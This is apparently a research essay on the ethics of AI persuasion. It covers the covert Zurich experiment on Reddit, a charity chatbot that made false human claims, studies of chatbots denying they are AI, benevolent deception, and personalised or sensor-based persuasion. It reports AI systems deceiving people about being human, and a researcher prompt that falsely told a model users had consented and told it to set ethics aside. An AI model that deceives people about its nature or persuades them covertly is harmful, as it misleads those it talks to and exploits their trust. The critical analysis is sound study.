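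Research ethics allows some concealment. In Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, who study misinformation, explain that researchers sometimes disguise the exact purpose of a study because people would otherwise react unnaturally. A study of fake news might, for instance, be described to participants as a study of news consumption. But Murphy and Greene say participants should know from the start that they are taking part in research and should explicitly agree to the use of their data. They also say researchers should take steps to avoid harming participants.

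United States federal rules are more permissive in that they let an ethics board waive consent altogether if the risk is minimal, the waiver doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare, and the research could not practicably go ahead otherwise. A study that would merely be less realistic with consent doesn't obviously meet the last condition. Where appropriate, researchers must also give participants the relevant information afterwards.

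### What debriefing can repair

A debriefing can correct participants' false beliefs about who the persuader was, let them withdraw their data, and give them someone to complain to. Having to explain a deception to the people they misled also gives researchers a reason to mislead them less. *Empirically Studying Research Ethics with Interface* cites a proposal to make debriefing standard in field experiments, partly to hold researchers accountable.

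Donations are fairly easy to correct if the debriefing comes in time. Shi and colleagues could have recorded each donation, then revealed that Jessie was a bot and let people change the amount. The experiment could still have used the original amount, and participants would have made an informed decision about what to give. The difference between the two amounts would also have been an interesting result.

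Opinions are harder to restore. David Rand, a senior researcher on the election project, told Vanguard that after a month, about half of the persuasive effect remained in Britain and a third in the United States. Telling people afterwards that an AI had supplied the arguments might not undo much of this effect, since an AI label barely changed the effect of the written messages that Gallegos and colleagues tested. A debriefing would probably have to address the arguments as well as their source to reverse a change of opinion.

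A debriefing also cannot replace consent, because someone who would have refused to take part learns about the study only after it is over and can at most withdraw their data. It works only if the researchers can find everyone involved, which is simple with paid participants and difficult on a public forum.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on users of r/changemyview who had not agreed to any research. On this Reddit forum of almost 4 million users, people post an opinion, ask others to argue against it, and award a symbol called a delta to anyone who changes their view.

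The researchers replied to 1,061 posts through semi-automated accounts, according to their anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They filtered out posts that required recent knowledge and randomly assigned each of the rest to one of three kinds of reply. For the first, language models saw only the post. For the second, the team further trained a model on comments that had earned deltas so that it would match the forum's style. For the third, one model inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their last 100 posts and comments, and other models used these inferences to write the reply.

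The Zurich team's system drafted 16 replies to each post, and a model chose one through a knockout tournament. An account posted the chosen reply after a random delay of at least ten minutes. A researcher reviewed every comment for harm, but some of the published comments were written as if by invented people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The review was a version of the monitoring that Wang and colleagues had asked for in their fifth safeguard, and how well such monitoring works depends on what the reviewers count as harm.

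The researchers mentioned consent in one place, their instructions to the profiling model, which 404 Media published in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. They wrote that users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", though none had. They also told the model not to worry about ethics or privacy, presumably so that it wouldn't refuse.

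Unlike Jessie's participants, the posters had asked strangers to change their minds, so in one respect they had agreed to more. The researchers relied on this when they called the forum "an ethical scenario". But the forum bans undisclosed AI comments, so posters had good reason to think any argument came from a person. They also hadn't agreed, by inviting debate, to let someone compile a profile of them from a hundred old comments.

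### The ethics review

The researchers wrote in their draft that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports a less flattering account from the university. In April 2024, the committee received an application for a project of four studies on using AI to reduce political polarisation, and it called the one involving AI agents in online forums "exceptionally challenging". It advised the team to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, though the university said this advice was not legally binding. The team told participants nothing until the experiment was over and knowingly broke the forum's rules.

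In April 2025, the forum's moderators reported in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that the researchers had moved from the "values based arguments" in their application to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. If so, the committee never reviewed the profiling, arguably the most intrusive part of the study.

It is also unclear who was responsible. The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September, before the experiment began, and that no Zurich researchers or students were working on it at the time. Yet its ethics commission told the moderators that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. Zurich's data protection commissioner, who was concerned about the profiling, said she would first have to determine whether to investigate the university or individuals.

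### The researchers' defence

The researchers told the moderators that disclosing the AI would have made the study "unfeasible". They apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. In a comment quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, they added that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. In their draft, they said they wanted a real forum because paid participants in artificial settings know that researchers are watching and may behave differently.

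The Zurich team had a point about realism, but there were other ways to study covert persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 participants to different chatbots. For eight weeks, one chatbot quietly argued against its users' view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. It shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. Participants knew they were using a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether AI comments pass as human on a forum. That narrower question is the strongest justification for the Zurich team's study.

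The benefits were smaller than the headline result suggests. In the draft, 18% of personalised replies and 17% of generic ones earned a delta, against 3% of ordinary human comments. The researchers excluded 583 of the 1,061 posts from these figures because the posts had been deleted. If none of those would have produced a delta, and deletions were equally common for each kind of reply, the 17% would fall to about 8%. That is still well above 3%, but the human figure comes from whatever users wrote, not from a randomly assigned group. Since no replies carried an AI label, the experiment cannot show the effect of disclosure.

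The draft also reports that users never raised concerns about AI-written comments, and treats this as a sign that bots could blend into online communities. Reddit, however, removed 21 of the 34 bot accounts, according to Pursuit's *'We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person or a program'*, and a Reddit spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of them before the researchers came forward.

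### The complaint and the outcome

The researchers contacted the moderators in March 2025 and described this as a disclosure step in the approved study. The moderators filed an ethics complaint, waited for the university's reply and told the forum in late April. Anyone who had stopped reading the forum by then could easily have missed the news.

In their complaint, the CMV Mod Team asked the university to advise against publication, review how the study was approved, apologise publicly and require researchers to get moderators' permission before interacting with users. They wrote that they would have refused permission if anyone had asked. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions without experimenting on its members. They also argued that such experiments harm communities as well as individuals.

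Outside researchers mostly took their side. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, wrote on social media that the experiment was among the worst violations of research ethics she had seen, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias called it unethical without qualification in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*. The appeal to a good purpose may not persuade the public either. Straub's *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats* describes research in which nearly 40% of users said transparency mattered most to them in social-media experiments, more than chose any other factor, including the purpose of the research.

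The university at first defended publication, telling the moderators that the project yielded important insights, that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. It also said it had no legal power to block publication. After the public reaction, the researchers offered a "full and deeply felt apology", decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments begin. Neither Reddit nor the university appears to have announced how the legal demands or the internal investigation ended.

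## Did the agents deceive the people they persuaded?

A persuasive agent can deceive people about itself by hiding that it is a machine, denying it when asked, or saying things that only a human could truthfully say. Jessie, the 2020 charity chatbot, hid its identity only from the half of participants who saw no bot label. But everyone, including those who saw the label, received scripted claims that were false because only a human could truthfully make them.

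Whether a false claim counts as deception depends partly on intent. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) defines deception as a deliberate act to make someone believe something known to be untrue. There is no sign that Jessie's designers wanted people who saw the bot label to think the program had a family. However, Babel and colleagues also count humanlike design as deceptive when designers adopt it without thinking about its effects, which they call a "sin of omission", and Jessie fits that description fairly well.

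### Sentences borrowed from people

Jessie took its appeals from sentences that human persuaders had typed a year earlier. Shi and colleagues list examples that include "I will donate to Save the Children myself" and a story about a brother who agreed to swap birthday gifts for donations.

The script allowed such claims. Self-modelling, where the persuader announces a gift of their own, was the fourth of six appeals, and the personal story was last. Someone who agreed to donate early might hear neither, but someone who kept refusing would be promised a gift that the program had no money to make. The most reluctant people were therefore the most likely to hear something false. If a user asked whether Jessie would donate too, the honest answer would have been that it could not.

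The promise "I will match your donation" is arguably worse than the story about the brother, because it concerns the user's money. A person who sees "Jessie (bot)" can dismiss the story, but might reasonably think the charity or the researchers are offering to double the gift. The researchers could have made the promise true by paying the match, but their article doesn't mention any such payment.

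Human persuaders, unlike the agents, could keep these promises, but some of the promises may have been false when people first typed them. In the 2019 study by Wang and colleagues, only 42% of persuaders donated, though the paper doesn't report how many of those who promised to give did so.

Some people who saw the bot label still took Jessie for a human, perhaps partly because Jessie used sentences borrowed from humans. We can't tell from this experiment, because Jessie drew on the same set of appeals in every group.

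The stock of sentences was fixed, so someone could have removed the false claims by reading through it and deleting every sentence that only a human could truthfully say. Jessie would have lost most of two appeals, but the 2019 analysis had found no significant link between either appeal and donations.

### How many of the lines need a human speaker?

Gros, Li and Yu (2022), in *Robots-Dont-Cry*, measured how common such lines are. Yu had also worked on both charity studies. The team took about 100 short exchanges from each of nine sources, mostly chatbot training datasets. Mechanical Turk workers read two lines at a time, imagined a machine saying the second, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the machine could truthfully say it. A line passed if its mean and median ratings were both at least 3.

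| Source of the lines | Possible for a machine |
|---|---|
| Booking restaurants and similar tasks | Nearly all |
| Persuaders in the 2019 charity study | About 90% |
| Sympathetic listeners | About 90% |
| Conversations based on Wikipedia articles | About 86% |
| Reddit | About 80% |
| Small talk between strangers | About 70% |
| Blender, a research chatbot | About two-thirds |
| Blender 2, mostly answering questions about whether it was a robot | About two-thirds |
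| Invented personal profiles for chatbots | About half |

Charity persuasion was one of the safer sources. Even so, a failure rate of 10% adds up over a conversation. If each line independently has a 90% chance of being possible for a machine, the chance that a ten-line conversation contains at least one impossible line is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65, or 65%

The ten-line figure is rough. With 100 lines sampled, the true failure rate could plausibly be between 5.5% and 17.4%, which would put the ten-line figure between 43% and 85%. The lines in a conversation also aren't independent, since someone who has invented a family may mention it again.

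For Jessie, 65% is probably too high for people who agreed to give at the first request and too low for those who heard every appeal. Jessie's opening questions came from templates and contained no claims about the speaker. If every borrowed appeal carried the average risk, a user who heard six would have a 47% chance of meeting at least one impossible line, but the self-modelling and personal-story steps were much more likely than average to include one.

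The ratings have other limits. The researchers left out lines of more than 220 characters, which may have removed some of the longer personal stories. They also left out lines with web addresses, which a machine can usually send without pretending to be anyone. Each line had only about four raters for each kind of machine, and a line passed even if every rater gave it exactly 3. The raters judged excerpts from conversations they had not taken part in.

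The machines were also hypothetical. Some raters imagined a friendly chatbot from 2027 and others a futuristic humanoid robot. A future robot might have money to donate, so a rater could accept "I will match your donation" as possible even though it was false when Jessie said it. The word "truthfully" could also have led raters to reject statements for ordinary factual errors, although Gros and colleagues found few signs of this in the raters' explanations.

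Many of those explanations were too vague to use. The most common clear one was that machines can't have feelings or preferences. Six raters objected to lines about marketing or money, all from the charity study. They were uncomfortable with a machine saying them, but not much more comfortable with a human saying them, so truthfulness isn't the only thing people care about.

Filtering the output was harder than cleaning a fixed set of sentences. One of the team's better classifiers caught 84% of the impossible lines, but about 59% of the lines it flagged were fine. The researchers also suggested preventing such lines by having the people who write training conversations play a machine, instead of playing themselves as the persuaders did in 2019.

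### Denying it when asked

In an earlier project, *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset* (2021), the same three researchers, Gros, Li and Yu, directly asked Amazon's Alexa, Google Assistant and Blender "are you a robot?" in 100 different wordings in January 2021. They also tested Blender with a persona that described it as a chatbot.

| System | Clearly said it wasn't human | Said so vaguely | Claimed to be human | Other replies |
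|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 2 | 13 | 2 | 83 |
| Google Assistant | 34 | 1 | 0 | 65 |
| Blender | 7 | 1 | 70 | 22 |
| Blender with a chatbot persona | 40 | 3 | 28 | 29 |

Alexa gave a vague answer comparing itself to the aurora borealis. Most of its other replies were error tones or some version of "I don't know", which are unhelpful but hardly deceptive. Blender was much more deceptive because its developers had trained it on human conversations, and people normally say no when asked whether they are robots. Similarly, Jessie claimed to have a brother because it reused what people had said about themselves.

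Giving Blender a chatbot persona helped, but in 25 of its other replies it claimed to be both a chatbot and a human. Gros and colleagues warn against reading the counts as everyday failure rates because they weighted rare and common wordings equally. The counts also don't show how current models behave.

The researchers' main aim was to help developers recognise the question. They wrote a grammar, a set of rules for combining interchangeable phrases. For example, "are you a" or "am I talking to a" could be followed by "robot", "chatbot" or "real person". They expanded it with suggestions from crowdworkers and added near misses such as "do you like robots?". The finished dataset had 6,800 sentences. For 2,720 of them, the system clearly ought to say it isn't human. For 3,400, that answer would be wrong or insufficient, and the other 680 were ambiguous.

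They then tested several classifiers on 370 new sentences from crowdworkers:

| Method | Questions caught | Sentences labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The grammar itself | 47.6% | 70.0% |
| Logistic regression on word counts | 80.4% | 79.2% |
| BERT, a pretrained language model | 93.7% | 89.5% |

The grammar missed more than half of the questions but had no false positives. BERT missed about one in sixteen. So by 2021, a developer who wanted a chatbot to answer honestly could make it recognise most questions about whether it was a bot, although the researchers hadn't tested this in a full system that also had to handle thousands of other requests.

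Some questions fell between those that prompt an agent to deny being a bot and those that prompt false human claims. The researchers put "are you a mother?" among the sentences for which a standard "I am a chatbot" wouldn't be a sufficient answer. This matters for a persuader like Jessie, which asked some people whether they had children, because a natural response is to ask the same question back. A detector built on this dataset would be trained not to flag that question.

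In a separate survey, people rated the honest answer, "I am a chatbot," 5.8 on a seven-point scale for trustworthiness, compared with 2.3 for "I am human" and 2.5 for "Sorry, I don't know." But the survey labelled the speaker as a chatbot, so people could see that "I am human" was a lie. In a real conversation, a person deceived by that answer wouldn't know to distrust it.

*AI-washing* (2025), an experiment on companies, has a similar limitation. People felt more betrayed by a firm that denied using AI while using it (5.51) than by one that truthfully said it didn't (4.37). But a firm that already uses AI has to either deny it or admit it, and firms that admitted it scored 5.06. Lying therefore added 0.45 points to the sense of betrayal, rather than 1.14. Both studies measure reactions to a lie that people know about, so they give a deployer who doesn't expect to be caught little reason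 to be honest.

### May a system lie for a good end?

Some evidence suggests that people are surprisingly tolerant of persuasive lies. Guerini, Pianesi and Stock (2014), in *Is it morally acceptable for a system to lie to persuade me?*, gave 124 Italian students versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In one version, either a stationmaster or an intelligent surveillance system urges a bystander over an intercom to push a large man off a bridge to stop the trolley. The students said whether it was morally acceptable for the persuader to use those words.

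| What the persuader does | Judged acceptable |
|---|---|
| Explains truthfully that one death will save five people | 57% |
| Lies that the man will survive | 55% |
| Adds that Alex will become a hero | 37% |
| Adds that Alex will feel guilty for life if the five die | 24% |

The figures are averages over three scenarios. Students found the lie about as acceptable as the honest argument and much more acceptable than either emotional appeal. Whether the persuader was a human or a machine made no detectable difference. Taken at face value, these ratings would make Jessie's attempts to stir guilt more objectionable than inventing a brother.

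In *Ethical Dilemmas for Adaptive Persuasion Systems*, Stock, Guerini and Pianesi (2016) report a second study with 237 Americans that produced the same ranking. When asked in general terms, 81% called persuasion by a machine morally unacceptable, but this attitude did not affect how they judged specific cases. General surveys may therefore overstate how much people would object to a particular persuasive chatbot.

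The results are a poor basis for letting a charity chatbot lie. The stakes in the scenarios ranged from five lives to half of humanity, and the students judged lies told to Alex, not to themselves. Stock and colleagues suggest that people tolerated the lie because the liar takes responsibility for the death, whereas an honest persuader leaves Alex to decide whether to kill someone. If that is right, the tolerance shouldn't extend to donations, because a donor doesn't need to be protected from responsibility for a gift.

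What the lie is about may matter too. *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024) describes research in which people accepted a robot's lie about the outside world when it spared someone pain, but not a lie about the robot's own abilities. Unlike the trolley lie, which was about the outside world, Jessie's claims to have children and money were about the bot itself.

Defenders of benevolent deception have better examples than charity appeals. *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction* (Adar, Tan and Teevan, 2013) defines it as deception meant to benefit the user as well as the developer, and argues that designers have neglected its positive uses. Shim and Arkin (2016) tested a deceptive robot with elderly people and report that the deception helped them. Babel and colleagues give the examples that are hardest to dismiss. A chatbot might say "I will miss you if you die" to a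 suicidal person while human help is on the way, or tell a chemotherapy patient that it will be upset if they skip their medication. It seems perverse to insist on accuracy about the machine's feelings if saying these things saves a life.

An agent can also persuade people by claiming feelings it doesn't have. Babel and colleagues describe an experiment in which a small humanoid robot tried to influence people's guesses about the number of jelly beans in a jar. The robot had significantly more influence when it said that using its guess would make it happy than when it cited its computer vision. This supports the claim that some lies work, which is also the reason to worry about them.

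Even if we accept the medical cases, they don't justify what Jessie did. The suicidal person and the patient benefit from the lie, whereas Jessie's users gave up part of their pay for children elsewhere. Jessie's deception therefore doesn't meet Adar and colleagues' definition of benevolent deception, unless the satisfaction of giving counts as the benefit. There was also no emergency. Jessie could have made its case with true statements about the charity, and there is no good evidence that claiming to be human raised more money.

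Honest persuasion isn't always strong enough. Stock and colleagues describe a system meant to get someone to take polluting waste to a distant depot, but it has no convincing argument for the trip. It could lie about a fine, or argue honestly for a worse option, such as labelling the waste and leaving it in the basement. Stock and colleagues don't say which is right. The honest option seems better to me only because its drawback is visible. The waste stays in the basement, where someone can still deal with it, while a person who discovers that the fine was invented may ignore the next warning.

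Deception can also reduce trust in honest systems. *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025) studied displays that vehicles use to communicate with people outside them. Participants who learned that the display might deceive them trusted it less, whether or not it did.

Guerini and colleagues quote a traditional rule that designers should never try to persuade people of anything the designers themselves wouldn't consent to be persuaded of. This rule covers the goal of persuasion but not the method. Someone might be happy for an agent to persuade them to give to Save the Children but still object if it invented a brother to do so.

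Babel and colleagues would make openness about being a machine the norm, and let a system explicitly claim to have feelings or a self only in rare life-or-death cases. They add that European Union law may prohibit such claims even then. They also want people to agree beforehand, in a conversation that covers the system's goals, the methods it may use and the risks. But the vehicle study suggests that warning people about possible deception may weaken the trust that the deception relies on. A patient might still agree, while well, to be deceived if they later refuse treatment. It is harder to see why a donor would agree in advance to hear false stories from a charity.

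## How were people profiled, and did it make persuasion work better?

The hope in both charity studies was that a future agent could use answers to their 62 survey questions to pick the appeal that suits each person, but neither study showed that this works. In the largest experiment since then, giving language models personal information made them more persuasive by less than half a point on a 100-point scale.

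### The 23 scores

The scores came from four questionnaires.

| Questionnaire | Questions | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Big Five personality traits | 25 | Extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism, openness |
| Moral foundations (what people weigh when judging right and wrong) | 23 | Care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity, freedom |
| Schwartz values | 10 | Conformity, tradition, benevolence, universalism, self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security |
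| Decision style | 4 | Rational, intuitive |

Wang and colleagues planned an agent that would work out a person's traits by itself and tailor its messages to them. They pointed out that if each strategy worked equally well on everyone, the agent wouldn't need to know anything about the user. The case for profiling therefore depends on an interaction between trait and strategy, which a logistic regression can represent like this:

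log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* · *T* + *c* · *S* + *d* · *T* · *S*

Here *p* is the chance that someone gives, *T* is their score on a trait, and *S* is how much the persuader uses a strategy. The coefficient *b* links the trait to giving when the persuader doesn't use the strategy, and *d* measures how much better the strategy works as the trait score rises. An agent that picks appeals to suit people needs to know *d*, while *b* is enough for a fundraiser who only wants to decide whom to approach.

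### What the 2019 study found

Across all 1,017 conversations, people who were more agreeable or put more weight on caring for others gave more often. Each extra point of agreeableness went with about 1.8 times the odds of giving (coefficient 0.58), and each extra point of care with about 1.5 times (0.38). The regression had 37 coefficients, including those for age, income and other demographics, so chance alone would make about two of them significant at the 5% level. The links with agreeableness and care were significant at the 0.1% level, so they would remain significant if the 5% threshold were divided by 37 to correct for this. The weaker links with age, benevolence and a rational decision style might not.

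These results show who gave to a children's charity, which may differ from who was easy to persuade. Caring people might have given just as much if nobody had tried to persuade them.

Wang and colleagues could link traits with strategies only for the 252 persuadees whose conversations they had labelled. Emotional appeals were associated with more giving among extraverts (interaction coefficient 0.54). Personal questions, such as "Do you have kids?", were associated with more giving among more neurotic people (0.76) but less among people who put more weight on authority (−0.97).

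The paper prints results for 13 traits and 10 strategies, which makes 130 pairs. If none of them had a real link, the expected number of significant results at the 5% level would be:

130 × 0.05 = 6.5

About 11 of the 130 pairs were significant. If the tests were independent and none of the links were real, 11 or more would be significant about 6% of the time. This is weak evidence that some of the links are real, but it doesn't show which ones. More than half could be false positives, and the paper mentions no correction for the number of tests. It also has no table for the ten values. If the team tested those too and found nothing, they tested 230 pairs and should have expected 11.5 false positives, about as many as the significant results they reported.

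Besides chance, another problem is that persuaders picked their own strategies as the conversation went along. A persuader who sees that someone is moved by the news from Syria may follow up with another emotional appeal, even though that person might have given anyway. To find out whether emotional appeals work better on extraverts, researchers would have to assign the appeals at random. Wang and colleagues warned against reading too much into these interactions.

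A year later, the team could have run this test with their chatbot, Jessie. Instead, Shi and colleagues had Jessie use its appeals in the same order for everyone because, they said, the 2019 study had found no significant interaction between appeals and personal traits. The 2019 paper had reported several, though it was reasonable not to rely on them.

### Language models with personal data

With language models, researchers can test personalisation directly by giving the same model personal information in some conversations and withholding it in others.

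In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. Each debate lasted ten minutes, and the opponent was either GPT-4 or another participant. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The odds of agreeing more with the opponent afterwards were 81.2% higher when GPT-4 had this information than when a human debated without it.

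That comparison changes the debater and the data at the same time. GPT-4 without the facts already had odds 21.9% higher than the human debaters, although the difference was not significant. Dividing one by the other gives the effect of the data alone:

1.812 / 1.219 = 1.487, or 48.7% higher odds

This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9% lower odds to 127.6% higher. The original article reported it as significant (p = 0.04) because of a calculation error, which Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues corrected in September 2026 in *Author Correction*. Human debaters who received the same six facts did slightly worse than those who didn't, but that difference wasn't significant either.

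*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) misreads the 81.2% as the gain over a persuader without personal data, and cites it as evidence of a consensus that personalisation is decisive. The researchers then personalised the messages from every model they tested, so their results can't show whether personalising helped.

A much larger study found a much smaller effect. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran experiments on political issues with 76,977 British adults and tested three ways of personalising:

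- They added the participant's starting attitude, and the reasons the participant had written for it, to the model's instructions.
- They trained the model further on earlier conversations that came with this information and nine demographic and political facts.
- They gave all of this information to a second model, which scored a dozen or more candidate replies at each turn and picked the one it predicted would persuade that person most.

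Overall, personalisation added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no personalisation method added more than 1 point in any experiment. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that each extra factual claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion, which would make the effect of personalisation about equal to that of one or two extra claims.

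Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested personalised charity appeals in two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans. Each participant saw six short social-media posts for cancer charities and could keep a real 10-cent bonus or divide it among the charities. Some posts were generic, some suited the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and some suited a person with the opposite profile. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest.

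In the first experiment, matched posts raised no more than generic ones, though mismatched posts did worse. In the second, matched posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for mismatched ones. The gain of 2.6 percentage points over generic posts was worth about a quarter of a cent per post.

GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both experiments, so the model can't have tailored them any better the second time. The human writers were new, and they wrote their matched posts for people like themselves, which may have helped. The six posts also competed for the same 10 cents. A charity with a matched post may have gained at the expense of the others, so the result doesn't show that tailoring made people more generous overall.

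### Why the results differ

These results conflict less than they seem to. The comparison between GPT-4 with and without personal data involved only about 300 people, so the estimate is very imprecise. Hackenburg and colleagues found an effect of 0.43 points. If we assume a standard deviation of 25 points, about the same as in the British policy experiment on AI labels, that corresponds to roughly 3% higher odds, which is within the interval that Salvi and colleagues reported in their correction.

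A chatbot without a profile can also learn about people from what they say. The conversations in the British study lasted seven turns on average, which gave participants time to state their objections. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences in each of three stages. This gave it less opportunity to respond, so background facts may have helped more.

If this were the main reason, tailoring would reliably improve messages that can't respond, but it doesn't. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), describes three experiments on AI-written messages. The first found no significant gain from tailoring political messages to demographic and political data. The second found a significant gain across several subjects, and the third found a slight one for political advertisements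 matched to personality.

How much tailoring helps probably also depends on how strong the generic message is. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the number of factual claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between their conditions. If a relevant fact persuades most people, whatever their age or personality, tailoring can't add much.

### Profiles without a survey

Someone who has answered 62 questions knows that researchers have collected information about them, but a language model can build a profile without asking any questions. Salvi and colleagues cite research that inferred personal traits from Facebook likes, Reddit and Twitter posts, and the pictures people liked on Flickr. In their 2024 survey of persuasive agents, Chen and colleagues call it crucial to choose strategies that fit both the persuadee's psychological state and the conversation.

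Even small talk can supply data for profiling, since a friendly question about someone's children can also be a way to collect information. An assistant that stores notes from earlier conversations could use details, such as a child's illness or trouble paying the rent, that people shared for another reason.

In these cases, people may not know that a profile exists. The system doesn't ask them questions they could decline to answer or give them a chance to correct a wrong guess, and they can't easily tell that it chose an argument for them in particular. Asking for their consent is also harder because data collection doesn't begin at a single moment.

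So far, there is little evidence that inferred profiles make persuasion more effective. In the Zurich experiment on Reddit, replies based on inferred traits did barely better than generic ones. In the British study, one method used people's own written reasons for their views, and it added less than a point. That result is only a hint about the effect of stored memory, because the reasons were a short reflection on one political issue. Months of private conversation could reveal much more, but none of these experiments tested that.

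Wrong guesses could also make tailoring counterproductive. In the second experiment by Caffier and colleagues, readers rated GPT-4.5's posts for persuasiveness on a seven-point scale. Matched posts scored 4.93, generic posts 4.94 and mismatched posts 4.55. If a system inferred the right profile 80% of the time, its average rating would be:

0.8 × 4.93 + 0.2 × 4.55 = 4.85

That is slightly worse than sending everyone the generic post. The calculation probably overstates the harm, because the mismatched posts were wrong about nearly everything and a real system would usually make smaller mistakes. Ratings also predict donations poorly, since mismatched posts raised about as much as generic ones in that experiment.

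Some systems could use involuntary signals. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset while GPT-4 Turbo argued against opinions they held. In two of each person's four conversations, the model received data on changes in their heart rate and pupil size, and was told to infer their state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. Participants learned about this only after the second conversation.

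While the sensing was secret, participants rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive with it than without it on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). Across all four conversations, sensing was associated with an extra shift of 0.57 points towards the chatbot's position, also on a seven-point scale. That equals 9.5 points on a 100-point scale, about 22 times the effect of personalisation in the British study.

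The true effect is probably smaller, because with so few people a result is unlikely to be significant unless the estimate happens to be large. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the signals from that of the extra instructions. In a pretest, judges almost always noticed emotional adaptation when the model had both, but only 15% of the time when it had the instructions alone. That suggests the signals changed the replies, but the pretest didn't measure persuasion. The chatbot's style was also more assertive with sensing. On average, 68% of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark, compared with 92% without sensing.

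After participants learned about the sensing, the difference in ratings shrank to 0.33 points. However, these conversations always came last, so tiredness or practice could explain some of the change. Sensing's effect on opinions did not clearly change, though 24 people are too few to rule out a change. People who know that a headset measures their pupils still don't know which replies the measurements have affected. Wei and colleagues recommend letting people inspect how a system adapts to them and giving them a mode without sensing.

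### Who is easily persuaded?

Shi and colleagues studied the profiles of Jessie's donors to find out who might be more easily persuaded, so that they could prepare countermeasures against unethical persuasion. Men had about 1.9 times the odds of giving, and people with medium incomes had about 2.2 times the odds. Each extra point on the caring score was associated with about 1.5 times the odds.

These results come from a smaller sample, limited to people who believed Jessie's name tag. The 2019 study found no significant link between giving and either sex or income, but its analysis assumed that giving rises or falls steadily with income, so it would have missed a peak at middle incomes. Only the link between caring and giving appeared in both studies, and caring people would be expected to give to a children's charity. Neither study can distinguish people who are easy to persuade from people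 who are generous.

If the results are right, a dishonest fundraiser could use them to choose whom to target. Suppose a woman outside the medium-income group has a 45% chance of giving. For a man with a medium income and the same caring score, the coefficients imply a chance of about 77%. The fundraiser could contact people like him first and send everyone the same message. This requires only the coefficient *b*, so the weak evidence for tailored messages doesn't rule out this misuse. Protecting the same people would be harder, because someone would have to find them before the fundraiser did and give them an effective warning.

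Orchinik and Rand tested a general warning that made a language model less persuasive and required no personal data. Protection therefore doesn't have to start with identifying vulnerable people.

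## Do today's models say they are AI when asked?

Today's models often don't say they are AI when asked. In two sets of tests run in 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, most language models said they were AI when they had no assigned role. Many stopped saying so when their instructions gave them a human name or a job, and very few said so when their instructions told them to hide it.

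Whether a model says it is AI when asked matters for general-purpose agents because labels depend on the deployer. A lender can choose not to put "bot" beside an agent's name. Another deployer may label its website chat but forget its text messages, and a phone call has no screen to label. But if a developer trains a model to answer honestly, the model keeps that behaviour wherever it is deployed.

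People also have more need to ask whether they are talking to an AI. The Week's *AI has passed the Turing test* describes an experiment in which people talked with a human and a machine and then guessed which was which. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a persona, but 36% when it wasn't. Personas also make models less likely to disclose that they are AI.

### Separating identity from role

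*Disclosure by Design*, the institute's March 2026 paper by Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, proposes that a model should clearly say it is an AI whenever a user directly asks. The rule separates identity, which is a fact about the system, from role, which is a part the system can play. For example, an AI can also be a maths tutor, but it can't truthfully claim to be human.

| Question | Must the model disclose? |
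|---|---|
| "Are you human?" | Yes |
| "You're still an AI, right?" | Yes, stepping out of any role |
| "Are you my girlfriend?" | No, this asks about a role |
| "Are you a woman?" | No, this asks about a role |
| "What was your childhood like?" | No, this only hints at identity |

The last row is a problem when the agent is trying to persuade. A fundraising agent could tell donors about its children and still comply with the rule, as long as it admitted to being an AI when asked outright. The rule doesn't distinguish between a companion app, where an invented personal history may be exactly what the user wants, and a charity appeal, where it gives donors a false reason to trust the agent.

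### Role-play that people have chosen

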